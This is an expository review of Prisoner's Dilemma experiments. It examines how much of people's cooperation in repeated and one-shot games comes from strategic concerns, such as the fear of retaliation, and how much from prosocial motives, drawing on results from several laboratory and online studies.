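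Experience does not always lead to cooperation, even when two selfish players could sustain it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 indefinitely repeated games each. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability δ was 1/2 or 3/4. With R = 32, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.72. At δ = 1/2 they cannot, and cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience. In the other five combinations of R and δ they can, but in some of these cooperation remained low even after dozens of games.

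### Cooperating with a computer

Human partners gain from cooperation, so the experiments above cannot rule out that future rounds matter partly because they give kind people more to gain by cooperating in the first. Duffy and colleagues largely removed this possibility by having participants play against a computer that used grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and in each round the screen showed them what the computer was about to do.

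First-round cooperation rose steeply with δ in three groups. Among 100 university students, it rose from about 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7, and among 149 online workers it rose from 25.5 to 74 per cent between the same values. In a later group of 101 students, who played in a laboratory and faced some higher continuation probabilities, it rose from 15 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 78 per cent at δ = 0.85. Each person played at every value of δ used with their group, so the increases reflect changes in the same people's behaviour.

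Duffy and colleagues used the survey estimates to predict how pairs of people would play at the same continuation probabilities. Moving from δ = 0.1 to 0.7 would raise first-round cooperation from 46 to 56 per cent among beginners, and from 16 to 63 per cent among people who had played 25 games. Students playing the computer responded more strongly to δ than these estimates predict for either group. If people responded to δ mainly out of concern for their partner, replacing the partner with a computer should have weakened the response. The students' response was probably stronger because they knew how the computer would react, whereas a person facing another person has to guess. The comparison is inexact because the estimates come from experiments with different instructions and payoffs.

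The experiment also shows that people sometimes cooperate without a human beneficiary even when it lowers their own expected earnings. At δ = 0.4, defecting throughout earns 140 points on average and cooperating throughout earns 125, yet more than half of both the students and the online workers opened with cooperation. The difference was only 15 cents, since a point was worth one cent. At δ = 0.1, where cooperating earns 40 points less on average, far fewer people opened with cooperation. Duffy and colleagues attribute this pattern to inattention, arguing that people notice the payoffs only roughly and otherwise rely on what usually works for them outside the laboratory.

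The evidence for this comes from choices in all rounds. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking responded more strongly to δ. Among those who did less well, people who described themselves as patient cooperated more, though the link was weaker for the online workers. Self-reported altruism had no significant relationship with cooperation in either group, which is unsurprising because the partner was a machine. First moves can therefore differ because of attention, reasoning or patience, even when there is no human partner to benefit from cooperation.

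### Changing the risk of opening with cooperation

In human pairs, the opening move should depend on strategic risk as well as on the chance of another round. The formula for δ* leaves out S, so if players needed only δ* to choose that move, changing S alone would not affect their choice.

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette shows that the first move does change when later punishment becomes possible. They measure the loss from cooperating with a defector relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, as (P − S)/(R − P). Raising this ratio by one, with the other conditions unchanged, lowers first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in a player's first game and 8 points in the seventh. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that strategic risk also matters in games of known length. Some players who open these games by cooperating and plan to defect near the end would presumably defect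 immediately if misjudging the partner led to a larger loss.

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, changed this risk without changing the payoffs or δ*. They used the six combinations of R and δ from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. Their 540 participants in Valencia each played 50 repeated games. In some pairs, both players chose at the same time in each round. In others, one player chose first and the partner saw that choice before responding.

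A player who sees the partner's move before choosing can cooperate only if the partner did, and so never has to risk earning S. The player who moves first still takes that risk, but can expect a partner who wants to sustain cooperation to cooperate in return. For games with simultaneous moves, the table shows how confident a selfish player must be that the partner will use grim trigger, rather than always defect, before opening with cooperation. The last column shows how taking turns changed first-round cooperation in the final 20 games.

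| δ | R | Confidence needed with simultaneous moves | Effect of taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Defecting is always better | No significant change |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | Rise of about 40 points |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | Rise of about 40 points |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | Rise of about 40 points |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | No significant change |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | No significant change |

Taking turns made little difference where a selfish player had no reason to cooperate or where cooperation was already fairly safe. In the three cases where taking turns raised cooperation, first movers also cooperated more than people who moved simultaneously. Neither group could see their partner's choice before deciding, so the first movers must have been responding to how they expected their partner to react.

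Reduced risk may only partly explain these first movers' choices. With simultaneous moves, a player can earn 50 by defecting against someone who opens with cooperation. When players take turns, a first mover who defects against a conditional cooperator earns only 25, because the partner sees the defection and defects too. Taking turns therefore makes cooperation safer and also lets the partner punish defection in the same round.

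Requiring more people to cooperate also raises the risk. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) had University of Pittsburgh students play in groups of different sizes with δ = 3/4. In one version, everyone earned $20 if all cooperated. If anyone defected, each cooperator earned $2. A lone defector earned $29, and any other defector earned $11. The critical continuation probability is 0.5 whether the group has two members or four.

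With these payoffs, a selfish player should open with cooperation if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will use grim trigger. Suppose she thinks each person has a 60 per cent chance of using it, independently of the rest. She should then cooperate in a pair, but in a group of four the chance that all three others will use it is only 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so she should defect. In the last five of 20 games, 50 per cent of participants in pairs opened with cooperation, compared with 3.5 per cent in groups of four.

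Vespa and colleagues also ran a version in which cooperating cost much less. A lone cooperator earned $10 instead of $2, and a lone defector earned $21 instead of $29. Now 79 per cent opened with cooperation in groups of four, and 36 per cent in groups of ten.

Their measure of strategic risk does not fully explain these opening moves. By that measure, the pairs with the high cost and the groups of four with the low cost face equal risk, because in both, cooperation is worthwhile only if each other player has at least a one-in-three chance of using grim trigger. Yet first-round cooperation was 29 percentage points higher in the groups of four. In later rounds the rates were much closer, at 45 and 41 per cent. People seem more willing to try cooperating when a failed attempt costs little, even if they think it will probably fail.

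Players who care about others, as well as selfish ones, should be more cautious in larger groups. In these games, one person's cooperation benefits another member only if all the remaining members cooperate too, so players who care about the others have less reason to cooperate when they doubt that everyone will. The fall from 50 to 3.5 per cent therefore does not show how many of those who stopped cooperating were selfish.

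### From group averages to individual motives

The experiments with human pairs show that the prospect of future rounds makes more people cooperate in the first round. In Dal Bó's dice sessions, the first-round cooperation rate was 37 percentage points higher at δ = 3/4 than in one-shot games. So at least 37 in every 100 first-round choices at δ = 3/4 depended on the prospect of future rounds, and the number would be higher if some players cooperated only in one-shot games.

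But a choice can depend on the future without being selfish. Priya and Tom, from the earlier examples, can both switch from defection to cooperation when a game has more rounds, although only Priya has a prosocial motive. Their switches would count equally toward the 37 points.

Questionnaires and other tasks do not separate these motives cleanly either. Ghidoni and Suetens found that people who scored higher on measures of prosociality cooperated more in first rounds, and so did people who were more willing to take risks, as one would expect if cooperating in the first round is partly a gamble that the partner will cooperate too.

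Their sequential games show motives more clearly, because the second player knows what the partner has just done. With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, a selfish second player should always defect, since the expected gains from later rounds are too small to make up for the 18 points lost by returning cooperation. Of the 54 people who had a partner cooperate first in this version, 18 cooperated in return more than half the time. Ghidoni and Suetens regard them as people who prefer to cooperate with a cooperator. When δ is above δ*, selfish players also have reason to return cooperation, so doing so no longer distinguishes the two kinds of player.

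Everyone in these games sometimes moved first and sometimes second, so Ghidoni and Suetens could also check how the same 18 people behaved when they moved first. Fourteen of them cooperated less often than would have earned them the most money, given how often others in their group returned cooperation. They were willing to reward a cooperative partner even at a cost to themselves, but many of their first moves were defections.

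## What does a one-shot game measure once retaliation is removed?

In a one-shot game, the partner has no later round in which to retaliate, return a favour or respond to a reputation. Tom, who only wants money, would therefore defect, but Maria would still cooperate. If every player were like one of these two and understood the rules, the cooperation rate would equal the share of players like Maria.

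Actual cooperation rates are harder to interpret. Conditional cooperators defect if they expect their partner to defect, so the rate depends on beliefs as well as motives. Some players may defect because they fear getting S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Players who cooperate may be altruistic, dislike inequality or want the largest joint payoff, but some may have misread the payoffs or be following a habit.

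### A single decision or a series of strangers

In the purest one-shot experiment, each participant makes one choice and leaves. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports such an experiment with 348 people. Charness and colleagues knew of no earlier one that varied the payoffs under these conditions. The design is expensive. Participants earned about $11 on average for one choice and one guess, and each session took about 40 minutes.

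Many researchers instead have people play a series of one-shot games with changing partners. Retaliation can then still reach a defector through contagion, as in the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Carl. Suppose eight people play in random pairs that change after each game, and anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. Anna defects against Ben in the first game. In the second, she has a one-in-seven chance of meeting him again. If she doesn't, Ben defects against someone else, and in the third game two of her seven possible partners are defectors. Her chance of meeting a defector in the second or third game is about 39 per cent. With 100 people, it would be about 3 per cent. In a small group, a selfish Anna who expects this reaction has some reason to cooperate, even though each game lasts only one round.

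Dal Bó's rotation rules out contagion, but participants can still learn from one game to the next, as Gächter, Lee and colleagues point out in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024). One solution is to tell participants nothing about their partners' choices until the end, and then pay them for one randomly chosen game. This also prevents contagion, because nobody can react to an earlier partner's move. But choices can still change with practice. When Gächter and colleagues had people play eight games this way, cooperation declined over the eight games.

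### The same motives under different payoffs

In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, a player earned $7 for defecting against a cooperator and $1 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual defection paid each player $2. The payoff for mutual cooperation, R, was $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. After choosing, participants guessed what percentage of people had cooperated and earned another $3 if they were within five percentage points.

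| R | Cooperation rate | Average guess | β needed to cooperate with a certain cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 32% | 0.67 |
| $4 | 34% | 43% | 0.50 |
| $5 | 51% | 48% | 0.33 |
| $6 | 60% | 58% | 0.17 |

In the last column, β is again the weight that a player who is ahead gives to the partner's payoff. If the partner is certain to cooperate, cooperating gives a utility of R and defecting gives 7(1 − β) + β, so the player cooperates if β is at least (7 − R)/6. Someone with β = 0.4 would defect when R is $3 or $4 and cooperate when it is $5 or $6, even though she cares about her partner equally in each case. If two researchers studied the same population with different payoffs, one could conclude that a quarter of people are prosocial and the other that well over half are.

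Beliefs about what others will do also matter. Only 4 per cent of those who guessed that fewer than a tenth of people had cooperated did so themselves, while all 12 people whose guess was at least 90 per cent cooperated. This fits conditional cooperation, since a selfish player should defect whatever she expects. But participants guessed after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice or assuming that others were like them. To check, Charness and colleagues asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess also rose with R, from 46 to 63 per cent, so the link between payoffs and beliefs does not come only from people's own choices.

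Each extra dollar paid for mutual cooperation raised the cooperation rate by about 12 percentage points, but by only about 3 points among players with the same beliefs about whether others would cooperate. Much of the effect may therefore come from people expecting more cooperation when it pays better, although the experiment cannot show whether these beliefs cause choices or follow from them.

Raising R also changes two incentives at once, increasing the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection and reducing the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that varied these incentives separately, along with the loss from cooperating with a defector. In one experiment, 154 students and 119 online workers played all eight games without feedback. In another, about 1,600 online workers played one game each.

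| Incentive | Measure | People who played eight games | People who played one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from mutual cooperation | (R − P)/R | Raised cooperation | Raised cooperation |
| Gain from exploiting a cooperator | (T − R)/T | Lowered cooperation | No significant effect |
| Loss from cooperating with a defector | (P − S)/P | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Increasing the first measure from 0.2 to 0.6 raised cooperation by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the group. It was also the only incentive with a clear effect in a preliminary experiment with 62 people and 15 games. Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation mattered only to people who played several games because the contrast between games drew their attention to it. If so, the number of games a researcher uses can change how selfish participants appear.

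It is surprising that the loss had no effect, given how strongly strategic risk affects repeated games. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the loss matters only to people who expect their partner to defect, and most of them want to defect anyway. But in a repeated game, even a selfish player may be deciding whether to risk S for the sake of later rounds.

Participants in these experiments also showed signs of error. Among those who played all eight games, 37 per cent of students and 43 per cent of online workers at least once cooperated in a game with a larger possible loss but defected in an otherwise identical game with a smaller one. Among people who played a single game, beliefs about what the partner would do depended heavily on the arbitrary labels of the two options. Most seem to have expected their partner to choose the option labelled A, whatever the payoffs. A conditional cooperator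 with that belief could cooperate or defect depending on how the experimenter labelled the options.

### Which prosocial motive?

Cooperation could rise with R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, because people want a larger joint payoff (efficiency), want to help whoever is worse off (maximin), or dislike unequal outcomes and, among equal ones, prefer those that pay more. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to separate these motives by making mutual cooperation pay the two players different amounts.

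Their participants were 150 students, and the other payoffs were the same as in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. In one game, mutual cooperation paid both players $4. In another, it paid one player $4 and the other $6. If the player who gets $4 in both games wants a larger joint payoff, she should be more willing to cooperate when her partner would get $6. If she cares about the lower of the two payoffs, she should be equally willing in both games, because mutual cooperation makes that payoff $4 in each. If she dislikes inequality, she should be less willing when her partner would get $6.

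When both players chose at the same time, 37 per cent of people in this position cooperated in the equal game and 24 per cent in the unequal one. Of the three motives, only inequality aversion predicts this fall. But in a version with payoffs several times larger, 31 per cent cooperated in the equal game and 28 per cent in the unequal one. That difference is too small to favour any of the three motives.

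People may cooperate less in the unequal game because they dislike the outcome, or because they expect their partner to dislike it and cooperate less. Players who stood to get $6 did expect less cooperation from partners who would get only $4.

### When one player sees the other's choice

A sequential one-shot game can remove this uncertainty for the second mover, who sees the partner's choice before responding. With the strategy method, the researcher also learns how each person would treat a cooperator, even if the actual partner defects.

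Schneider and Shields also had the same participants play their games this way. The table compares the participants' choices when both players moved at once with their choices after the partner had cooperated. In the unequal game, half of them got the smaller payoff and the other half got the larger.

| Payoffs from mutual cooperation (own, partner's) | Both choose at once | Partner has cooperated |
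|---|---|---|
| $4, $4 | 37% | 37% |
| $4, $6 | 24% | 35% |
| $6, $6 | 51% | 57% |
| $6, $4 | 36% | 57% |

Once players knew that their partner had cooperated, inequality made almost no difference. Those who would get $4 cooperated nearly as often when their partner would get $6 as when their partner would also get $4, and those who would get $6 cooperated equally often in both cases. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality aversion explains their data best, but the second-mover choices weaken that conclusion, because doubt about whether the partner would cooperate could account for much of the effect they found in simultaneous games.

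Even under the strategy method, a first mover faces retaliation within the same round, so a selfish person can have a reason to cooperate, and the choice does not cleanly measure prosocial motives. The second mover faces no retaliation. Averaged over the experiment's six games, 33 per cent of participants cooperated when both players chose at once, 40 per cent cooperated as first movers, and 42 per cent cooperated as second movers after the first mover cooperated. Only 1 to 8 per cent of second movers, depending on the game and group, cooperated after a defection.

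*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same people return cooperation whatever the payoffs, as they should if conditional cooperation were a fixed trait. In the study, 106 online workers and 143 students each chose a complete second-mover strategy in eight sequential games and learned nothing about their partner's choices until the end.

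| Behaviour over the eight games | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Always a conditional cooperator | 13% | 10% |
| Always a free rider | 13% | 19% |
| Changed strategy at least once | 74% | 71% |

Payoffs explain part of this switching. By the formula used above, a second mover returns cooperation if β is at least (T − R)/(T − S), where T − R is what she gives up and T − S is the gap in earnings she avoids. In one game, T was 600, R was 500 and S was 40, so the threshold was 0.18, and 48 per cent of both workers and students were conditional cooperators. In another, R was the same but T was 800 and S was 180, which raised the threshold to 0.48, and the share fell to 27 per cent of workers and 32 per cent of students.

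Selfish people who make mistakes could produce a similar pattern. If people are more careless when mistakes cost less, more of them will return cooperation by accident when T − R is small. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which 97 second movers each made choices in 64 games. This gave them enough data to estimate most individuals' error rates and how much weight each person gave to the partner's payoff.

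Participants were clearly attentive to the payoffs. In 16 games, exploiting a cooperator paid less than returning cooperation, so an attentive selfish player would cooperate. Second movers returned cooperation 97 per cent of the time in these games. When exploiting a cooperator paid twice as much as returning cooperation, they returned it about 20 per cent of the time.

Baader and colleagues could estimate how much weight 70 people put on their partner's payoff. A model that assumed these people were selfish but made errors correctly predicted 80 per cent of their choices, and allowing them to care about their partner raised this to 89 per cent. The weight averaged 0.41 and was significantly above zero for 64 of the 70. Most of the other 27 people behaved too consistently for the method to work, including 12 who always chose whatever paid them most and 6 who always cooperated.

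The experiment also tested whether second movers were rewarding kindness. A first mover who cooperates gives up the safer option of defecting, which would have earned both players P. If second movers were grateful for this, the weight they gave to their partner's payoff should have changed with P. It did for only 4 of the 68 people Baader and colleagues could test. In a later abstract, Baader and colleagues describe conditional cooperation as a result of how preferences interact with the incentives of a game, "not a fixed trait". The same motives may therefore lead a person to exploit a cooperator in one game and return cooperation in another.

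### Removing the partner's history

Researchers may also choose a one-shot game because earlier rounds hide the effect they want to study. In *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025) asked whether people cooperate less when defecting could save them from a loss (a payoff below zero). They started with payoffs such as T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2 and subtracted the same amount from all four. Subtracting 2.5, for example, makes only S negative, so a player who defects cannot lose money. Subtracting 6 leaves only T positive, so a player can avoid a loss only by defecting against a cooperator.

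Kuper-Smith and Korn first ran three experiments with repeated games, in which 114 people played 60 rounds with each of five partners. In the first experiment, cooperation was 3 percentage points lower in games where defecting could avoid a loss. There was no difference in the second experiment, but there was again a significant one in the third. In 79 per cent of decisions, players did what their partner had done in the previous round. Someone whose partner keeps defecting will probably defect whether or not the payoffs include losses, so losses could have little effect on the choice.

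Kuper-Smith and Korn then switched to one-shot games. In four experiments, cooperation was 13 to 27 percentage points lower when defecting could avoid a loss. The new design probably helped reveal this effect, but other things changed too. Participants in the one-shot experiments made hypothetical choices rather than playing for money, and most took part online. The researchers argue that people who avoid imaginary losses would probably avoid real ones too. That is plausible, but the effect may not be as large with real money.

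The partner's past behavior could not have affected a first-round choice in a repeated game either, but players would still have had future rounds to consider. Even without those rounds, the one-shot choices did not isolate prosocial motives. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change the gap between any two outcomes, so it should make no difference to an altruist, an efficiency-seeker or someone averse to inequality. Cooperation still fell after the subtraction, and a researcher who ignored the effect of losses could mistake the fall for a lack of concern for others.

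### Habits from repeated life

People may cooperate in one-shot games because they treat them like the repeated encounters of ordinary life, an explanation Charness and colleagues consider for their own results. If their game were repeated, the critical continuation probability δ* would be (7 − R)/5, which falls from 0.8 when R is $3 to 0.2 when R is $6, so cooperation would be easier to sustain at a higher R. People who have learned when cooperation usually works in lasting relationships might therefore cooperate more as R rises, even with a stranger they will not meet again.

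To explore the idea, they compared their cooperation rates with those in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment on indefinitely repeated games. Their index, (R − P)/(T − S), divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the full range of payoffs. When they averaged the repeated-game results across the two continuation probabilities, a straight line based on this index accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in cooperation. However, the fit used only seven data points and was weaker when they included only the games with δ = 3/4. Altruism and reciprocity also predict more cooperation when R rises, so similar patterns in the two kinds of game do not show that habit causes both.

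Dal Bó's experiment is more direct evidence that behaviour can spill over between games, since cooperation at δ = 1/2 depended on which games participants had played before. But they played with people from the same session, so they may have carried over an expectation about those people instead of a habit. The fall in one-shot cooperation with experience is equally ambiguous, because participants may be growing more pessimistic about others or unlearning a habit.

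Test scores give some reason to doubt that people cooperate in one-shot games mainly because they mistake them for repeated ones. Charness and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, expected less cooperation from others but were more likely to cooperate than lower scorers with the same beliefs. If cooperation were simply a mistake about the game, we would expect higher scorers to cooperate less.

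Second movers' choices provide a more specific test. In a lasting relationship, people who defect against a cooperator lose the most when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. People who follow a habit of protecting relationships should therefore return cooperation more often when P, the payoff from mutual defection, is low. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) analysed the online workers' choices in the eight sequential games and found no significant effect of P. The workers did return cooperation more often when defecting would hurt the first mover more. That harm would not change what a selfish second mover would lose from a broken relationship, so concern for the partner explains the pattern better than a habit of protecting one's own future earnings.

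A simpler habit, such as always returning a favour, might not depend on P, but it should not depend on the temptation to defect either. Most people, however, changed their strategy as the payoffs changed. Habit may still explain some one-shot cooperation, particularly among beginners.

A habit of cooperating can become a prosocial motive even if it began in repeated interactions. Suppose Maria learned as a child not to exploit people because they retaliated, and now dislikes exploiting them even when they can't. She still has a reason to cooperate when there is no future round. If instead she cooperates only because she hasn't understood that the game will end, she should start to defect once she understands the rules. She would cooperate in a single one-shot game in both cases, so that choice alone can't distinguish them.

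## How much of early cooperation is strategic?

The simplest way to estimate strategic cooperation is to subtract the cooperation rate in one-shot games from the first-round rate in repeated games. In Dal Bó's dice sessions, the difference is 37 percentage points, or about 80 per cent of first-round cooperation at δ = 3/4. Other experiments give very different estimates, because both rates depend on more than the threat of retaliation.

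### Subtracting the one-shot rate

Cooper and colleagues had 40 people at the University of Iowa play 20 one-shot games, each with a new partner. Another 30 people played ten one-shot games and then two ten-round games. The one-shot group cooperated 22 per cent of the time in its last ten games. In the repeated games, the second group cooperated in 52 per cent of all rounds with the first partner and 57 per cent with the second. Subtracting the one-shot rate gives an estimate of 30 to 35 percentage points of strategic cooperation over whole games. But the one-shot group had cooperated 38 per cent of the time in its first ten games, and using that rate instead lowers the estimate to 14 to 19 points. The later games are the fairer comparison because the second group had also played ten one-shot games before the repeated ones, but many studies have no such practice period.

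Cooperation follows different patterns in other one-shot baselines. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that cooperation held steady even over 200 one-shot rounds, and concluded that a significant number of people are altruists. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the experiment. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, by contrast, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues report that one-shot cooperation fell so far that three of the four groups had games in which nobody cooperated. A researcher who used those games as the baseline would count all first-round cooperation as strategic.

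The first-round cooperation rate is just as easy to change. Andreoni and Samuelson had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 20 two-round games, each with a new partner. In each round, a player either took a sum of points or gave the partner three times that sum. The sums for the two rounds always totaled 10 points, but the split varied from game to game.

| Share of the stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two |
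|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – |
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 30% | 16% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 70% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |
| All | – | 10% |

When the second round is worth nothing, the first is in effect a one-shot game, so its cooperation rate of 13 per cent can serve as the baseline. Subtracting this baseline gives 4 percentage points of strategic cooperation when a tenth of the stakes are in round two, and 65 points when nine-tenths are. By this method, strategic motives account for less than a quarter of the same students' first-round cooperation in the first case and five-sixths in the second.

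Some of that rise is unrelated to the future. Moving the stakes to round two means players give up less by cooperating in round one, and people cooperate more when they give up less. Even in round two, where nobody could retaliate, 38 per cent cooperated when the round carried a tenth of the stakes, but only 8 per cent when it carried nine-tenths. We can remove this effect by comparing a first round and a second round with equal stakes. With a tenth of the stakes, 78 per cent cooperated if the round came first and 38 per cent if it came second. The gap is 40 points instead of 65, but this comparison is also flawed, because players in a second round have already seen what their partner did in the first.

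The games with most of the stakes in round one are the easiest to interpret. A selfish player who gives in round one loses the sum she could have taken, whatever her partner does. She can gain only if giving makes her partner more likely to give in round two. If the two rounds have equal stakes, giving would have to raise that chance by at least 33 percentage points. If round two has a fifth of the stakes or less, no increase would be enough, because she would lose at least 8 points in round one and gain at most 6 in round two. About 16 per cent of students still gave in round one of those games, and a selfish strategy can't explain their choices unless they misjudged the payoffs.

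### Why the subtraction fails

Priya, in the earlier example, cooperated in round one of a repeated game because of what she hoped to share with her partner in round two. But a conditional cooperator who defects in a one-shot game may cooperate in the first round of a repeated game without thinking about later rounds, just because she expects others to cooperate more there.

Suppose a player gets a warm-glow bonus of 280 points from cooperating and thinks only about the present round. If she expects the 22 per cent cooperation rate found in Cooper and colleagues' one-shot games, she needs a bonus of 317 points to cooperate, so she defects. If she expects 70 per cent of people to open a repeated game with cooperation, she needs only 245 points, so she cooperates. Subtracting the one-shot cooperation rate from the first-round rate therefore counts her as a strategic cooperator, even though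 she isn't trying to influence her partner or avoid retaliation. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens point out that the same problem affects comparisons between people who keep one partner and people who change partners every round.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues collected evidence on these expectations from 162 students at a Spanish university. The students first took a 40-question test of abstract reasoning and played a dictator game, in which one person divides €10 with another who has no say. The researchers split them into four groups, based on whether they were above the median in reasoning and in the amount they gave, and paired them only within groups. Everyone played ten one-shot games and then three ten-round games. Before each choice, they predicted whether their partner would cooperate.

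Students rarely cooperated when they had predicted that their partner would defect. They did so in 1.5 per cent of one-shot decisions among the less generous students, 2.8 per cent among the more generous ones, and less than 6 per cent of decisions in the repeated games. Making a prediction first may have led some students to choose an action that matched it. Still, if nearly everyone who cooperates expects their partner to cooperate too, people could cooperate more in repeated games because their expectations change as easily as because they fear retaliation.

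How well students understand the game also matters. In the first one-shot game, the more generous students cooperated more and the better reasoners cooperated less. At the start of the repeated games, neither difference was significant. Cooperation rose significantly from the first one-shot game to the start of the repeated games in every group except the generous students with low reasoning scores, who had already cooperated relatively often in the one-shot game. Subtracting one-shot cooperation from cooperation at the start of the repeated games would therefore suggest that better reasoners cooperate more strategically. That may be true, but part of the generous low scorers' high one-shot cooperation may reflect a mistaken forecast, since they had expected more cooperation from their partners in one-shot games than they got.

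Over the whole first repeated game, better reasoners were more likely to cooperate, while the amount a student had given away made no difference. In the second and third games, reasoning made no difference either. These estimates compare students with the same expectations about their partner, so they would leave out any effect generosity has on cooperation by making students more optimistic.

### Altruism or reputation?

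Even a stable one-shot cooperation rate would not measure how many people have prosocial motives. Cooper and colleagues tried to estimate that number from individual choices in the last ten one-shot games. They classed people who cooperated in more than half of these games as altruists and those who cooperated in fewer than half as selfish, and treated choices that did not fit a person's type as mistakes. Five of the 40 people (12.5 per cent) were altruists by this definition, 34 were selfish and one cooperated exactly half the time.

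Of the five altruists, one cooperated in all ten games, one in eight, and the other three in only six. The people classed as selfish cooperated 14 per cent of the time on average, and because there were so many of them, they made more than half of all the cooperative choices. Some of these choices may have been mistakes, as the method assumes, but others may have come from conditional cooperators who were occasionally optimistic about a partner. Cooper and colleagues note that an altruist who defects because she expects her partner to defect also appears in their data to be making a mistake. The 12.5 per cent is therefore closer to the share of people who kept cooperating when few others did than to the share who had a prosocial motive.

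They then asked whether altruists alone could produce the cooperation in the ten-round games. If all selfish players defected from the start, cooperation would last only between two altruists. The rate above 50 per cent that they observed in the middle rounds would then require more than 70 per cent of people to be altruists (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But selfish players in a ten-round game earn more by cooperating at first once about 8 per cent of partners are conditional cooperators, so with that many altruists they would have reason not to defect from the start. The explanation also fails to predict the drop in the last round, because two altruists who had cooperated for nine rounds would have no reason to stop.

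Reputation building alone does not explain the cooperation either. In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, players never cooperate after a defection or in the last round. Only 3 of the 30 pairs followed both rules, and players cooperated in 14 of 60 cases in the last round. Cooper and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium in which cooperation falls below 10 per cent by round five, but in the experiment it stayed above 50 per cent through round nine.

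A combined theory, which includes both altruists and selfish reputation builders, allows for cooperation in the last round. It fitted about 30 per cent of pairs, three times as many as the reputation theory alone, but most pairs still did something it rules out, such as cooperating again after a defection. Andreoni and Miller judged the reputation theory more favourably, finding that it predicted cooperation well. Cooper and colleagues argue that a theory can match a group's average behaviour while describing few of its members.

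### Choosing separately for the last round

A more direct method is to ask the same person what she would do if the game continued and if it were about to end. Reuben and Suetens did this with an indefinitely repeated game at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Of their 180 participants, 60 played the main version, in 30 pairs that played one game each.

In each round, one player moved first and the other second. Before learning whether the round was the last, the first mover chose one action in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's action and whether the game continued. The computer then carried out the choices that applied. When second movers chose how to respond to cooperation, they did not have to guess what their partner would do in that round.

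The payoffs were T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10, and the continuation probability was δ = 0.60. This is just below the critical value of 0.61, so two players who know each other to be selfish cannot sustain cooperation. Reuben and Suetens chose these values to make the game resemble a finitely repeated one, where a selfish player has reason to cooperate only if she believes that some partners are not selfish. In a simplified version of the game, a selfish second mover does better by cooperating until the last round if more than 2.8 per cent of first movers would cooperate even in that round, because she can earn 33 points by defecting against one of them at the end.

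The table shows what second movers chose. They all defected against a partner who defected, except for unconditional cooperators and some of those in the last row.

| Second mover's plan | If the partner cooperates and the game continues | If the partner cooperates in the last round | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Cooperate | Defect | 33% |
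| Strong reciprocity | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | Varies | Varies | 13% |

Reputation builders cooperate strategically, while their partner can still respond, and exploit them when the game is ending. Strong reciprocators are conditional cooperators who return cooperation whether or not more rounds will follow. Reputation building accounted for 57 per cent of second movers' cooperative actions, unconditional cooperation for 17 per cent and strong reciprocity for 14 per cent.

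In the full list of plans, second movers chose to return cooperation 48 per cent of the time if the game continued. For 14 of those 48 percentage points, they would also have returned it in the last round. The other 34 points, or about 70 per cent of the cooperation they returned before the last round, therefore depended on the game continuing.

These shares come from only 30 second movers, so 6 per cent is about two people. Another 6 per cent of choices followed a plan of defecting against a cooperator while the game continued but cooperating with one in the last round, which makes little strategic sense. If confusion produced that plan, it could have produced some of the strong reciprocity too. Reuben and Suetens also suggest that they may have underestimated strategic cooperation, because each pair played only one game and people often need practice to learn that cooperating earns them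 more.

The study also included two control groups to check whether the unusual procedure changed behaviour. In one, participants knew before each round whether it was the last. In the other, they knew this and second movers also saw their partner's actual move before responding. Cooperation did not differ significantly among the three groups, but with 30 pairs in each, only large differences would have been easy to detect.

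### Why the first mover is harder to read

In 42 per cent of cases, first movers planned to cooperate if the game continued and defect if it ended. Reuben and Suetens do not count this as reputation building, although it looks like it. They say they "cannot fully identify the motivations for cooperation of first movers", because first movers have to act on what they expect the second mover to do.

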